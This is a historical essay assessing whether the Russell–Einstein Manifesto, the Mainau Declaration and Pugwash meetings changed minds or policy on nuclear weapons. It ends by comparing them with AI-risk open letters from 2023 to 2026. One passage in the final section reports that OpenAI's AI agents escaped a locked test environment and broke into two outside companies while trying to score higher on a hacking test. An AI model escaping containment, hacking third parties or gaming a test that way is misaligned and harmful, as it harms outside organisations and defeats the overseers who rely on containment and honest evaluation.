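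Evangelista argues that none of these considerations was decisive. Whether he is right depends largely on what Soviet leaders believed about missile defence technology by about 1970. If all their technical advisers had told them that no useful defence was in sight, they lost almost nothing by giving it up and got the agreement they wanted. They would have accepted the limits whether or not they thought missile defence was destabilising. But if they still had hopes for the technology, a general wish for better relations hardly explains why they gave up the chance to deploy it. In that case they probably needed a strategic reason, which Soviet scientists could supply.

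The surviving evidence does not favour either explanation, so it is reasonable to put the probability that the strategic argument made the difference at about one half. The probability that Pugwash made the difference must be lower, because the leaders might have accepted the same argument from American negotiators.

The treaty's own effect is also uncertain. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence that could stop a full-scale attack by the other. The treaty probably did more to improve relations between the two governments than to limit their weapons. By signing it, each publicly accepted that most of its cities would remain open to retaliation. This made each government's intentions easier for the other to predict, whatever either privately believed, and prepared the way for later negotiations.

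People who write about Pugwash also choose the ABM Treaty because they already think it was a success, which political scientists call selecting on the dependent variable. A case chosen this way can't show how often dialogues like Pugwash succeed. It can still show how a dialogue influences a government and how much it might achieve in the best case, which is useful if a few large successes account for most of the benefit, as they do in many attempts to influence policy. The black boxes are a useful comparison because the same organisation developed them in the same decade, with many of the same people, and they did not change the terms of the test ban treaty.

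The American Pugwash group spent so little that even a modest chance of influencing a treaty may have justified the expense. In 1963 its leaders estimated that they needed $50,000 a year, about $410,000 in 2019 dollars, and in most years the group operated on roughly half that. Karnofsky thought Rubinson's review made a fairly strong case that the conferences had influenced international politics, though he cautioned that it was a literature review and not a detailed case study. Rubinson points out that Pugwash left no institutional archive, which makes such a study harder.

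### Scientists in Moscow, voters in America

Evangelista's four steps concern only the Soviet government, but a treaty also needed American agreement. Von Hippel, a physicist who has worked on arms control for decades, discussed the American side at a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima in November 2025. He thinks politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged.

Von Hippel calls the partial test ban an environmental treaty rather than an arms control treaty, because it removed the fallout that people feared and let the weapons programmes continue underground. He explains that by the end of 1962 the nuclear powers had exploded more than 500 megatons, about 200 of them from fission, the main source of long-lived fallout. The public became especially worried about strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that researchers in St Louis measured in children's milk teeth.

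American scientists had explained their objections to missile defence for years without stopping the programme. In 1967 Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, made an issue of the Soviet lead in missile defence, and Johnson gave in and approved a national system. The army then decided to put the interceptors, which would carry nuclear warheads of up to five megatons, in the suburbs of big cities. Residents objected, and Congress began to listen to the scientists, who had said all along that an enemy could easily overwhelm the system. According to von Hippel, Nixon had to give it up by 1972 in return for limits on the Soviet system.

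Scientists in the two countries thus needed different kinds of help. The Soviet leadership respected its scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete for attention with many other groups. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* similarly says that Western scientists had little political power compared with grass-roots movements. Private meetings could matter in Moscow because a few well-placed people might take an argument to the leadership. In Washington the same argument had been public for years, and it prevailed only after voters had their own reason to oppose the system. The suburban protesters did not need to understand how a defence might reward striking first to object to hydrogen bombs near their houses.

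### What participants claimed

In September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, Millionshchikov drafted a report on fifteen years of Pugwash for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He wrote that Pugwash proposals had contributed to six agreements: the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Seabed Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty and SALT I. He said governments had examined several of the proposals and "used [them] in working out international agreements and treaties".

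Evangelista found the report in the Academy's archive, and notes that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to give Pugwash generous credit. His list includes the test ban, although the best-known Pugwash proposal on testing was not in the final treaty. His description of how the meetings worked is more convincing than the list because it claims less. He said they brought together people who knew the problems well and could unofficially inform the government bodies that dealt with them.

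The strongest testimony to Pugwash's influence comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. According to Rubinson's review, he told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons, and he singled out two of his advisers, Georgy Arbatov and the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Historians have no such first-hand account from Brezhnev or Kosygin. However, Gorbachev's remark reached the literature through Rotblat, whom it complimented. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits a wider antinuclear movement that included Pugwash. The two advisers also had many Western contacts.

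Among other things, these contacts provided information about American politics. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists discussed Star Wars, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Soviet officials were saying that there could be no disarmament while the plan went ahead. Stone told them to put disarmament first, because Americans would stop supporting Star Wars once both sides were reducing their missiles.

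Velikhov also revived the idea behind the black boxes. In May 1986 he invited an American non-governmental organisation to check that the Soviet Union was observing its own moratorium on tests. American seismologists set up instruments 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan, and a congressman held up the first recording in the House of Representatives. In July the House voted to join the moratorium. Pugwash did not organise the project, but the Soviet government had now let foreigners do what it had resisted in 1963. In *The impact of Pugwash*, Spencer records Rotblat's view that the conferences were largely educational and that their effects sometimes appeared only much later. Rotblat may well have been right, but his claim is very hard to disprove because the effects could appear at any later date.

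In 1995 the Nobel committee divided its Peace Prize between Rotblat and Pugwash for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world affairs and eventually to abolish them. The award is not evidence of what Pugwash contributed to any particular treaty. It also revived the old charge that Pugwash was a communist front. Evangelista and his fellow reviewers cite two examples of that charge, the Senate study of 1961 and a *Wall Street Journal* article from October 1995. Some critics make the milder claim that scientists who campaigned for arms control were "unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy", as Kraft and colleagues put it. Soviet hardliners suspected Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

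The critics' best example is the black boxes. Khrushchev presented a private suggestion by six scientists as a position that Western governments had accepted, and Kennedy had to correct him. In early 1963, Soviet representatives accused the United States of obstructing agreement by insisting on inspections that the boxes had supposedly made unnecessary. The American scientists did not intend this, but they had given the Soviet government a useful argument.

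Missile defence is harder for the critics to explain, because the Soviet side abandoned its original position and adopted one that American scientists had worked out. The Soviet Union may have agreed partly to halt a competitor with better technology, as critics could argue, but the United States had little to lose from the agreement, since Congress was already turning against the American system.

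## Did the 1955 statements persuade, or reveal who would take part?

Most of the evidence about the July 1955 statements is indirect. It consists of what newspapers printed, how governments replied, who offered to help and who still refused. Historians can follow a Soviet academician's opinions from one Pugwash meeting to the next, but the statements reached far more people, and hardly any of them wrote down what they had previously thought about nuclear war.

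### The first months

Many of the reporters who came to Caxton Hall on 9 July were sceptical or indifferent, and a few were hostile. Two and a half hours later, Russell thought most of them were convinced, apart from an American who had taken offence on his country's behalf. Afterwards he and his wife walked to the newspaper boards outside Parliament and found the manifesto in banner headlines.

Professional journalists contributed a good deal to the manifesto's publicity. In June Russell had asked the editor of the *Observer* how to launch it. The editor and his colleagues told him that publishing the text and the names would not be enough, and suggested a press conference. They offered to arrange and pay for it if their part stayed secret for the time being. The invitations did not reveal the subject, so in the week before the conference journalists telephoned Russell's house and rang the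 doorbell in search of a scoop. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Einstein's posthumous signature certainly increased the manifesto's immediate impact.

On 11 July the *New York Times* printed an editorial, which Pugwash quotes, agreeing that a world war would now be suicide for attackers and defenders alike. Hundreds of letters and cables arrived from individuals and groups, and Rotblat concluded that the manifesto had touched a chord with both scientists and the public. But people who write letters of support usually agreed beforehand. McMaster University's *The Manifesto is Released* describes acclaim from those who supported Russell's stand against nuclear weapons and disapproval from those who did not. One would expect that reaction if most readers were applying opinions they already held.

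Governments responded politely to the manifesto. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to Russell on 14 July that "only the abolition of war can finally remove the perils" facing mankind, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 64734* (2014). This was close to what the manifesto asked governments to acknowledge publicly, but Eden said it in a letter to Russell. Churchill's government had announced in February that Britain would make hydrogen bombs, and Eden's government went ahead with the plan.

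Canada's minister for external affairs, Lester Pearson, made a statement on the manifesto in the House of Commons two days after the launch, and the Russell Archives hold the copy that the Canadian High Commission sent to Russell. A reply on behalf of the Canadian prime minister followed on 22 July. According to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 64439* (2014), it said that Canada regarded nuclear weapons as a deterrent to war but would keep looking for a "more positive and permanent solution". The archives also record that the French president's office only acknowledged receipt. None of these replies, at least as the archivists describe them, mentions a change of policy or opinion.

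The American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Geneva on 18 July, but the manifesto did not cause the meeting, which they had agreed to in May. They settled almost nothing except that war must be avoided. That was Russell's main point, and his letter may have made it slightly easier for them to say. But Malenkov had said something similar in March 1954, and leaders could already oppose a world war publicly without Russell's help.

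Campaigners soon tried to use the manifesto in a particular negotiation. In October the communist-aligned British Peace Committee held a public meeting in Westminster and sent a message to the four powers' foreign ministers, who were about to discuss Germany, disarmament and East–West contacts. Russell and Powell were among those who signed the message, which referred directly to the manifesto. The talks collapsed in November. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, replied that a belligerent speech by the Soviet foreign minister was to blame, and Russell reluctantly agreed.

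### Soviet scientists in London

An association of parliamentarians who favoured world government had been planning a conference in London since June, before the manifesto appeared, so the meeting was not a direct result of it. At the conference, held from 3 to 5 August, three members of a Soviet delegation from the Moscow Academy, led by Alexander Topchiev, met Western scientists at County Hall. Russell thought it was the first time since the war that Soviet communists had attended a conference in the West. The manifesto may have helped with attendance, because the invitation in the Russell Archives, which lists Russell among the inviters, went out with a letter of 18 July, after the manifesto.

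Towards the end of the second day, the Soviet members of a committee could not agree with their Western colleagues, and the organisers telephoned Russell for help calming things down. The committee reached agreement, and at the final session Russell read out resolutions that everyone had accepted. A photograph in a New Zealand newspaper, The Press' *Russian Scientists at London Conference* (1955), shows one of the Soviet visitors shaking Russell's hand. According to the caption, the delegation pledged the help of all Soviet scientists in a campaign to banish war. Three private individuals could hardly have promised that, so they presumably had their government's approval. Moscow was already relaxing its rules on foreign contacts, and Soviet scientists also took part in the United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which opened in Geneva on 8 August.

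### Why Mainau drew less attention

Hahn and his colleagues soon found that the response to the Mainau Declaration was weak. Kant suggests two reasons. Russell had prepared his press campaign better, whereas the group around Hahn expected the declaration to spread on its own. They also took until the autumn to send it to all the laureates who might have signed. Hahn was still discussing this with Born on 17 September, two months after the launch.

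The comparison is useful because the texts were so similar. Hahn himself thought they said roughly the same thing. His list had eighteen laureates in the sciences and Russell's had eight, so Mainau should have made the bigger impression if readers had simply counted eminent scientists. But it came six days later and did not have Einstein. We can't tell from the comparison whether such statements work by persuading people or by showing them who else is willing to act, since a declaration that few people see does little of either. The comparison does suggest that even a distinguished list needs publicity.

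The declaration was better received among German physicists. At a meeting in Wiesbaden on 25 September, the members of their national federation welcomed both texts with "deep satisfaction and full agreement" and declared themselves obliged to warn against any misuse of their research. Like most people in Germany, they overlooked Born's signature on Russell's text and credited the text to Russell and nine others.

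The federation was a professional body in a country where, as Kant puts it, fear of communism was one of the most powerful political weapons, yet it endorsed a document that Joliot-Curie had signed. It endorsed Hahn's in the same sentence, which may have made this easier, because nobody would take Hahn, the president of the Max Planck Society, for a communist. The members may also have simply agreed with both texts, and relations between the blocs had improved since July.

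### Did public pressure restrain governments?

The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a multivolume history of the movement against the bomb, argues that governments held back because their citizens objected. *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb*, a History News Network article for the manifesto's fiftieth anniversary, applies this argument to the manifesto. In its account, the manifesto stirred scientists and citizens to found organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in the United States, which turned opinion against nuclear tests. Eisenhower then reluctantly accepted a moratorium in 1958, and Kennedy drew back from testing in the atmosphere and sent Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, to talk to Khrushchev.

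The first step is the weakest. SANE dates from November 1957 and the British campaign from January 1958, more than two years after Caxton Hall. The article names the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov among those who sprang into action, but in November 1955 his team tested a new and much more powerful hydrogen bomb. His efforts to limit testing came later. The article also lists the Mainau Declaration among the things the manifesto's signatories went on to do, although Hahn's group had been working on its text since the spring of 1955.

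*Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* offers another explanation for the timing, tracing much of the new movement's strength to the events of 1956. Khrushchev's revelations about Stalin in February and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in the autumn drove many people out of the Western communist parties. The World Peace Council refused to condemn the invasion and lost its dominance of the public debate. Many of the people who left the parties became core supporters of the independent campaigns, and in Britain protesters against the attack on Suez joined them. People who feared the bomb but did not want to march with communists could now join these campaigns instead. Their expectations about who else would take part had a large effect, but Khrushchev's revelations and the invasion did more to shape those expectations than Russell's list did.

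Sceptics reply to Wittner that policy did not change. The three nuclear powers went on testing and building hydrogen bombs after 1955, and West Germany, where Hahn's appeal should have counted for most, sought nuclear weapons for its army in 1956. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 only after each had rushed through a last series of explosions, and the Soviet Union started again in 1961. This is all true, but Wittner claims only that governments would have gone further without the protests. Writing about the years up to the early 1950s, he credits the movement with no more than a "braking action", if an important one, which could slow the arms race without stopping it. To refute him, a sceptic would have to show that governments would have done the same without the protests, and American officials' documented worries about world opinion before the test ban make that unlikely.

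Opinion polls would help only if pollsters had asked the same question shortly before and shortly after July 1955. A rise in opposition to testing between 1954 and 1958 could have come from fallout, Pauling's petition or news of further tests. To distinguish a change in people's own views from a change in what they thought others believed, pollsters would also have needed to ask people what they thought their neighbours believed, as the 1972 American survey on segregation did.

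Russell thought Pugwash largely responsible for the movement's greatest success, the test ban treaty of 1963, but he called the treaty "a soother of consciences and fears that should not be soothed". If public pressure produced the treaty, governments had relieved that pressure with a concession that let them keep their bombs.

### How much was new?

Russell had two purposes. One was to persuade. In Rome in April 1955 he proposed that the world's most eminent scientists issue a proclamation to make statesmen realise that war was useless. The N.Z. Press Association's *Bertrand Russell On World Peace* reports him as saying that some in America, China and Russia still did not realise it. His other purpose was to show that scientists could agree, and so might cooperate, in spite of their politics. In July, regretting that no communist had signed at Mainau, he wrote to the *Sunday Times* that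 he and Einstein had hoped to show this. He had told Joliot-Curie in June that without support from both camps "a large part of the purpose of the statement is lost".

The manifesto came late as an attempt to inform people, because newspapers had already carried the essential facts about fallout. Even local authorities were making plans. After Russell's broadcast of December 1954, a councillor from Battersea, in London, told him that residents were to run to Battersea Park when they heard the siren and pile into buses that would take them to the countryside. The manifesto was a revision of that broadcast. Russell had found it almost impossible to write anything fresh for the broadcast, and described it as a distillation of everything he had said before.

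Familiar facts can still change minds if someone puts them well. Russell and Einstein suspected that readers lacked imagination, because "the term 'mankind' feels vague and abstract" and people did not picture their own children dying. The editorial in the *New York Times* is the closest thing to a contemporary report of such an effect. Its writer thanked Russell "to the degree that he has waked us up", and hoped that he might have woken the communists too. "To the degree" is cautious, and people can be woken up to something whether or not they already knew it. The eloquence also put off Lord Adrian, who said yes when Russell asked whether he was refusing to sign because the text was too eloquent.

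Russell's broadcast is the best available test of the text's effect without a list of signatories, since it shared much of the Manifesto's wording but carried only his name. It brought him innumerable letters and more invitations to speak and write than he could accept, so the argument, or his delivery of it, was powerful by itself. But its most important consequences came through Born and Joliot-Curie, two physicists who already feared the bomb and whose letters both statements of 1955 grew out of. Born had just published an editorial urging German physicists to face their responsibilities, as their British and American colleagues had done.

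Persuasion alone does not easily explain what happened in India. Nehru had called for a halt to tests in 1954 and was friendly to Russell in February 1955, but his leading scientist, Homi Bhabha, was deeply doubtful about a manifesto and a conference, and Russell saw that he would get no help from official Indian science. Russell recalled that Nehru's friendlier attitude prevailed after the manifesto's launch, and the Indian government offered to help bring the conference to New Delhi. By then Nehru and Bhabha had learned that Russell could produce the signatures and that the world's press was interested, but nothing suggests they had learned anything new about hydrogen bombs.

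### Names as evidence

If the list of signatories worked as testimony, readers should have believed the warning more because men from opposing camps vouched for it. In December 1954, however, Russell was still sure that a scientists' memorandum would carry no weight in Russia unless every signatory was a communist or fellow traveller. Leopold Infeld, later the only signatory from a communist country, gave Born similar advice about Western readers when they met in Berlin. He said an initiative from Western scholars "not mixed with those who are known to be communists" would be of the greatest importance.

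A list of both communist and anti-communist signatories might be less convincing to each side than a list of its own people. A reader in Bonn who believed that communists would sign anything against the bomb might see Joliot-Curie's name and wonder whether the others had understood what they were signing. A reader without that suspicion might be impressed that a communist and an old enemy of communism agreed. The manifesto presumably had readers of both kinds, but we can't tell from the surviving reactions how many there were of each.

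Einstein's name plainly carried weight. Russell noticed that the journalists were struck by the way the signature had reached him after Einstein's death. They cannot have valued it as expert evidence on fallout, because Einstein had not worked on the subject. A careful reader would also not have counted the Mainau Declaration as a second, independent warning, because Born had a part in both statements and they shared three signatures.

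Treating the statements as testimony also does not explain the behaviour of the scientists who refused to sign. Urey, Siegbahn and Hahn did not need anyone to confirm the danger, but they studied the list of signatories closely because they wanted to know whom they would be associated with.

### Who came forward

After the launch, Russell received offers that the broadcast had not brought him. Within days, Cyrus Eaton wrote to praise the statement's "dramatic world-wide impact" and to offer money and a house. India offered to host the conference, and Aristotle Onassis offered money. They were responding to a project that now had famous backers and public attention, and to the manifesto's call for a conference, which the broadcast had not included.

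It is harder to find scientists who broke their silence because of the list. Linus Pauling heard of the manifesto secondhand and volunteered his signature, but he was already outspoken, as were Joliot-Curie and Rotblat. The manifesto mainly brought together people who had already been speaking out separately. The Mainau Declaration did more to draw out cautious scientists. The laureates Walter Bothe and Max von Laue signed soon after the launch, and within a year its list of signatories had nearly tripled. This looks like Granovetter's model, in which each new signature makes the next one easier. However, most of the growth came only after Hahn's office sent out the text, so some laureates may have been missing in July only because nobody had asked them.

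The Soviet scientists fit the model only partly, because they needed official permission as well as the company of other scientists. They refused to sign before the launch, although they wrote warmly about the plan. By November four academicians were probably willing to help start the conference, and three Soviet scientists came to Pugwash in 1957. In 1956 Russell invited the physicist Peter Kapitza to New Delhi after Kapitza had commented on one of his articles in a Moscow magazine. Suez and Hungary had already forced Russell to postpone the meeting when, that November, a department of the Communist Party's Central Committee considered whether the independent-minded Kapitza should travel. It judged the trip "inappropriate", and no list of Western names could have changed that decision.

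Hermann Muller, an American who had signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, thought that its list of signatories had not made it safe for Americans to take part. In July 1955 Russell asked him to organise the American side of the conference. Muller declined in August, saying that the American public would suspect anyone who sat down with delegates from communist countries. He recommended finding people like Arthur Compton, "regarded with favor by the leading political powers" at home. Compton had supported the Mainau Declaration but not the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. That autumn Russell and his colleagues planned to recruit an organising committee from the signatories of both statements, which might have supplied the respectable names Muller wanted, but they did not act on this plan until the following summer. When they sent out invitations for Pugwash in 1957, about a third of the scientists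 they invited came.

Expected participation cannot be the whole explanation. After a month of worldwide publicity, Muller knew exactly who had joined, but he was no bolder, because the people who could punish American scientists also knew.

### What Hahn's absence proves

Hahn agreed with Russell's text but did not sign it, which suggests that the other names mattered to him. It also counts against Russell's belief that a balanced list would attract people from every camp. Adding conservatives might have answered Hahn's complaint about left-wing bias, but he also told Russell that too many of the proposed signatories were communists or lived in the East. Every Soviet academician Russell recruited would have strengthened that second objection.

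His refusal did not necessarily reduce the number of people who spoke out. At their launches, the two lists had 29 signatures from 26 people, since three men signed both. A single list would probably have lost either the West Germans who were afraid of Joliot-Curie or Joliot-Curie himself. But neither list by itself showed the agreement across the blocs that Russell had wanted governments to see, and the second had difficulty getting attention.

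### The list first, the meetings afterwards

A mixed account fits the record better than any single explanation: the manifesto gathered people who were already worried, along with a patron and an occasion to meet, and the persuasion happened later in private. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch had drawn up the Pugwash agenda before the manifesto appeared, so Russell contributed less a set of ideas than a means of bringing people together. Once they met, they influenced one another. The quarrel in London in August 1955 ended in unanimous resolutions, the first Pugwash meeting settled an apparent dispute about radiation, and American scientists later seem to have changed Mikhail Millionshchikov's mind about missile defence.

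Rotblat and Rabinowitch might have found another sponsor without the manifesto. In that case, the manifesto only brought the meetings forward, and perhaps not by much, since they began two years after it. The scientists who accepted the invitation were also those most disposed to agree, so the meetings may have required less persuasion than their success suggests. This account is also about scientists and governments, and does little to explain why large numbers of people began to march in 1958.

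The most interesting evidence that the manifesto persuaded anyone comes from Moscow thirty years later. In *Perestroika*, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote of the need "to work out a new mode of thinking", which is close to the manifesto's sentence about learning to think in a new way. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said the manifesto had offered politicians the key to the most troublesome riddles of the age. Georgy Arbatov, one of his advisers, traced major ideas of the new policy to Einstein and Russell. Arbatov was also one of the two men Gorbachev singled out when he told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had shaped his views on nuclear weapons. The manifesto may therefore have reached Gorbachev through people who had spent years talking to foreigners. But all three men were looking back at a policy they had to defend at home, where it was more useful to credit Einstein than an American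 arms negotiator.

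## Expert statements on AI set against the 1955 statements

Two public warnings about AI drew worldwide attention in 2023, and the people behind both compared themselves with atomic scientists who had spoken out before 1955. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in AI development that March. In the same month, Akhil (2023) explained in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* why the Franck Report and Szilard's petition of 1945 were relevant again. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that "we need to be having the conversations that nuclear scientists were having" before anyone had built an atomic bomb. Both groups wanted to speak earlier than Russell and Hahn, whose 1955 statements came when Hiroshima and the fate of the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew were already widely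 known. In 2023 nobody had yet built the AI systems that most worried the organisers.

### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter was far more specific than anything in the 1955 statements because it specified who should stop doing what, and for how long.

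The letter contained little that specialists did not know. In its sharpest passage, the signatories cited OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and replied, "That point is now."

Hundreds of researchers and technology executives had signed the letter before publication, after the institute personally invited them. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of them why. They emailed 143 early signatories for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of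 it.

In 1955 Hahn agreed with Russell's text but refused to sign it because of the other signatories. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the director of research at a university's AI institute, did the reverse in 2023. He thought that the letter's request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but he signed because he could see that its main signatories might give it a public impact.

Many of those interviewed wanted attention from regulators and the public. The roboticist Alan Winfield said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others had the developers in mind and saw them as trapped by competition more than reckless. Benjamin Kuipers thought a pause unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to observe it. Peter Reiner believed that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since a company that slowed down could now point to a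 thousand experts who had recommended it. This is an argument from expected participation. Reiner admitted, however, that nobody could know whether the companies had slowed.

The interviews are weak evidence about signatories in general. Three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec wrote to did not contribute, and those who did were explaining themselves afterwards, when someone who had hoped for a pause might prefer to say he had never expected one. But even a few signatories like Vardi, who signed without endorsing the letter's argument, make it hard to read the list as expert testimony.

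The companies did not pause. By 2026, Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, was running a competing AI company.

### One sentence about extinction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety avoided most of these disagreements by asking people to sign a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The preface to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to make this easier and to "create common knowledge", a term from game theory, of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. Russell had similarly hoped to show that scientists of different politics could agree. In a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers also hoped to move the subject further into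 the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming absurd.

The signatories were more remarkable than the sentence they signed. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks on which modern AI depends. Scholars at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, whereas Russell had failed to get signatures from either the Soviet Union or China. The main absence was Meta, since none of its leaders had signed when the press release came out.

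A worried engineer at OpenAI could now see that his chief executive and two direct rivals accepted that AI might cause extinction, so he no longer risked looking like a crank by saying it. But he could not tell whether any of them would slow down if the others did, because the sentence they had signed contained no demand, and all three could keep building more powerful models without contradicting it.

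### Red lines and a prohibition

The organisers of the two main statements of 2025 tried to be more definite. On 22 September the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's page, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now claims over 300, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng.

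The call set a precise deadline but not precise lines. The organisers gave examples, such as a ban on letting AI control the launch of nuclear weapons, but said the campaign did not endorse any particular one. Scientists and diplomats were to settle the definitions later. This made the call easier to sign, but it left governments fifteen months to do the hardest part of the work.

They are very unlikely to finish in time. Just over five weeks before the deadline, the UN secretary-general was still urging countries to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). UN talks on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples, had ended a few days earlier with an agreement to hold more talks (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

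The other statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, appeared in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and strong public support. The preface again names common knowledge as an aim, this time of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that they included Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Anyone could sign, and by 2026 the institute counted 134,015 names. Beyond a certain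 point, such a total mainly measures public support, which is useful to politicians but adds little to what Hinton's signature already shows about the danger.

### The employees' appeal of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of hacking ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had made OpenAI pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

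A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. Each company and country, they wrote, was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if slowing ever became necessary, and that the signatories were not asking for an immediate pause.

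The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division signed, and so did Amodei. John Schulman, the chief scientist of a smaller company, Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This is better evidence of how people use such a statement than an organiser's preface, because it is a signatory's own reason for signing.

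The employees also knew things that outsiders did not. Readers learned something new when the people who run a company's experiments reported that AI may soon do their work, whereas Russell's readers could have found his facts in a newspaper. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the OpenAI researchers who signed were hardly defying their employer, much like the Soviet academicians who signed Pauling's petition in support of their government's policy. The signatures are better evidence that the companies were willing to discuss slowing down than that each employee took a risk by signing. The personal comments that 76 of them added are more revealing. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared the automation of research to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

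The petition had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Five days later Willison (2026) quoted a total of 1,324, an increase of 17 per cent. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) is a public endorsement by someone who had missed the petition because of a vacation. On 4 August a Democratic congressman, Josh Gottheimer, also backed the employees. His statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), also cited the recent break-ins, which may have moved him more than the signatures did. Many of those who spoke out that summer were responding to the same incidents rather than to one another.

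A government that wanted to follow expert advice on AI in 2026 would have had to choose between several statements. The Future of Life Institute also published a *Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March, and in July more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement on the economic effects of AI. According to the law firm CMS (2026), the signatories warned governments to prepare for a transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Another letter that July, which Willison also describes, defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later.

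### How the statements compare

All the main AI statements were appeals. The Göttingen physicists pledged in 1957 not to work on nuclear weapons, but none of the AI signatories pledged to refuse any kind of work. Many of the signatories who worked at AI companies were doing the work they wanted someone to slow.

| Statement | New to readers | Breadth | Main demand | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
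| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Little about the bomb | Communists and anti-communists, mostly Western | Governments should acknowledge that a world war cannot serve them | The first Pugwash conference, two years later |
| Mainau Declaration, 1955 | Little | Science laureates, many of them German | All nations should renounce force | More laureates signed |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Little | Academics and technologists with very different worries | A six-month halt to training above GPT-4 | No pause |
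| Extinction statement, 2023 | Which company heads were worried | Rival company heads; Western and Chinese scholars | None beyond "priority" | The companies continued |
| Red Lines, 2025 | Little | Former leaders, laureates, Western and Chinese scientists | An agreement by the end of 2026 | No general agreement by early December 2026 |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Who opposed a rush | Left and right, religious leaders, celebrities | A ban until two conditions are met | Signatures passed 134,000 |
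| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Insiders' view of how close automation is | Over 1,300 employees of competing companies | American support for tools to slow AI | Company heads publicly backed slowing |

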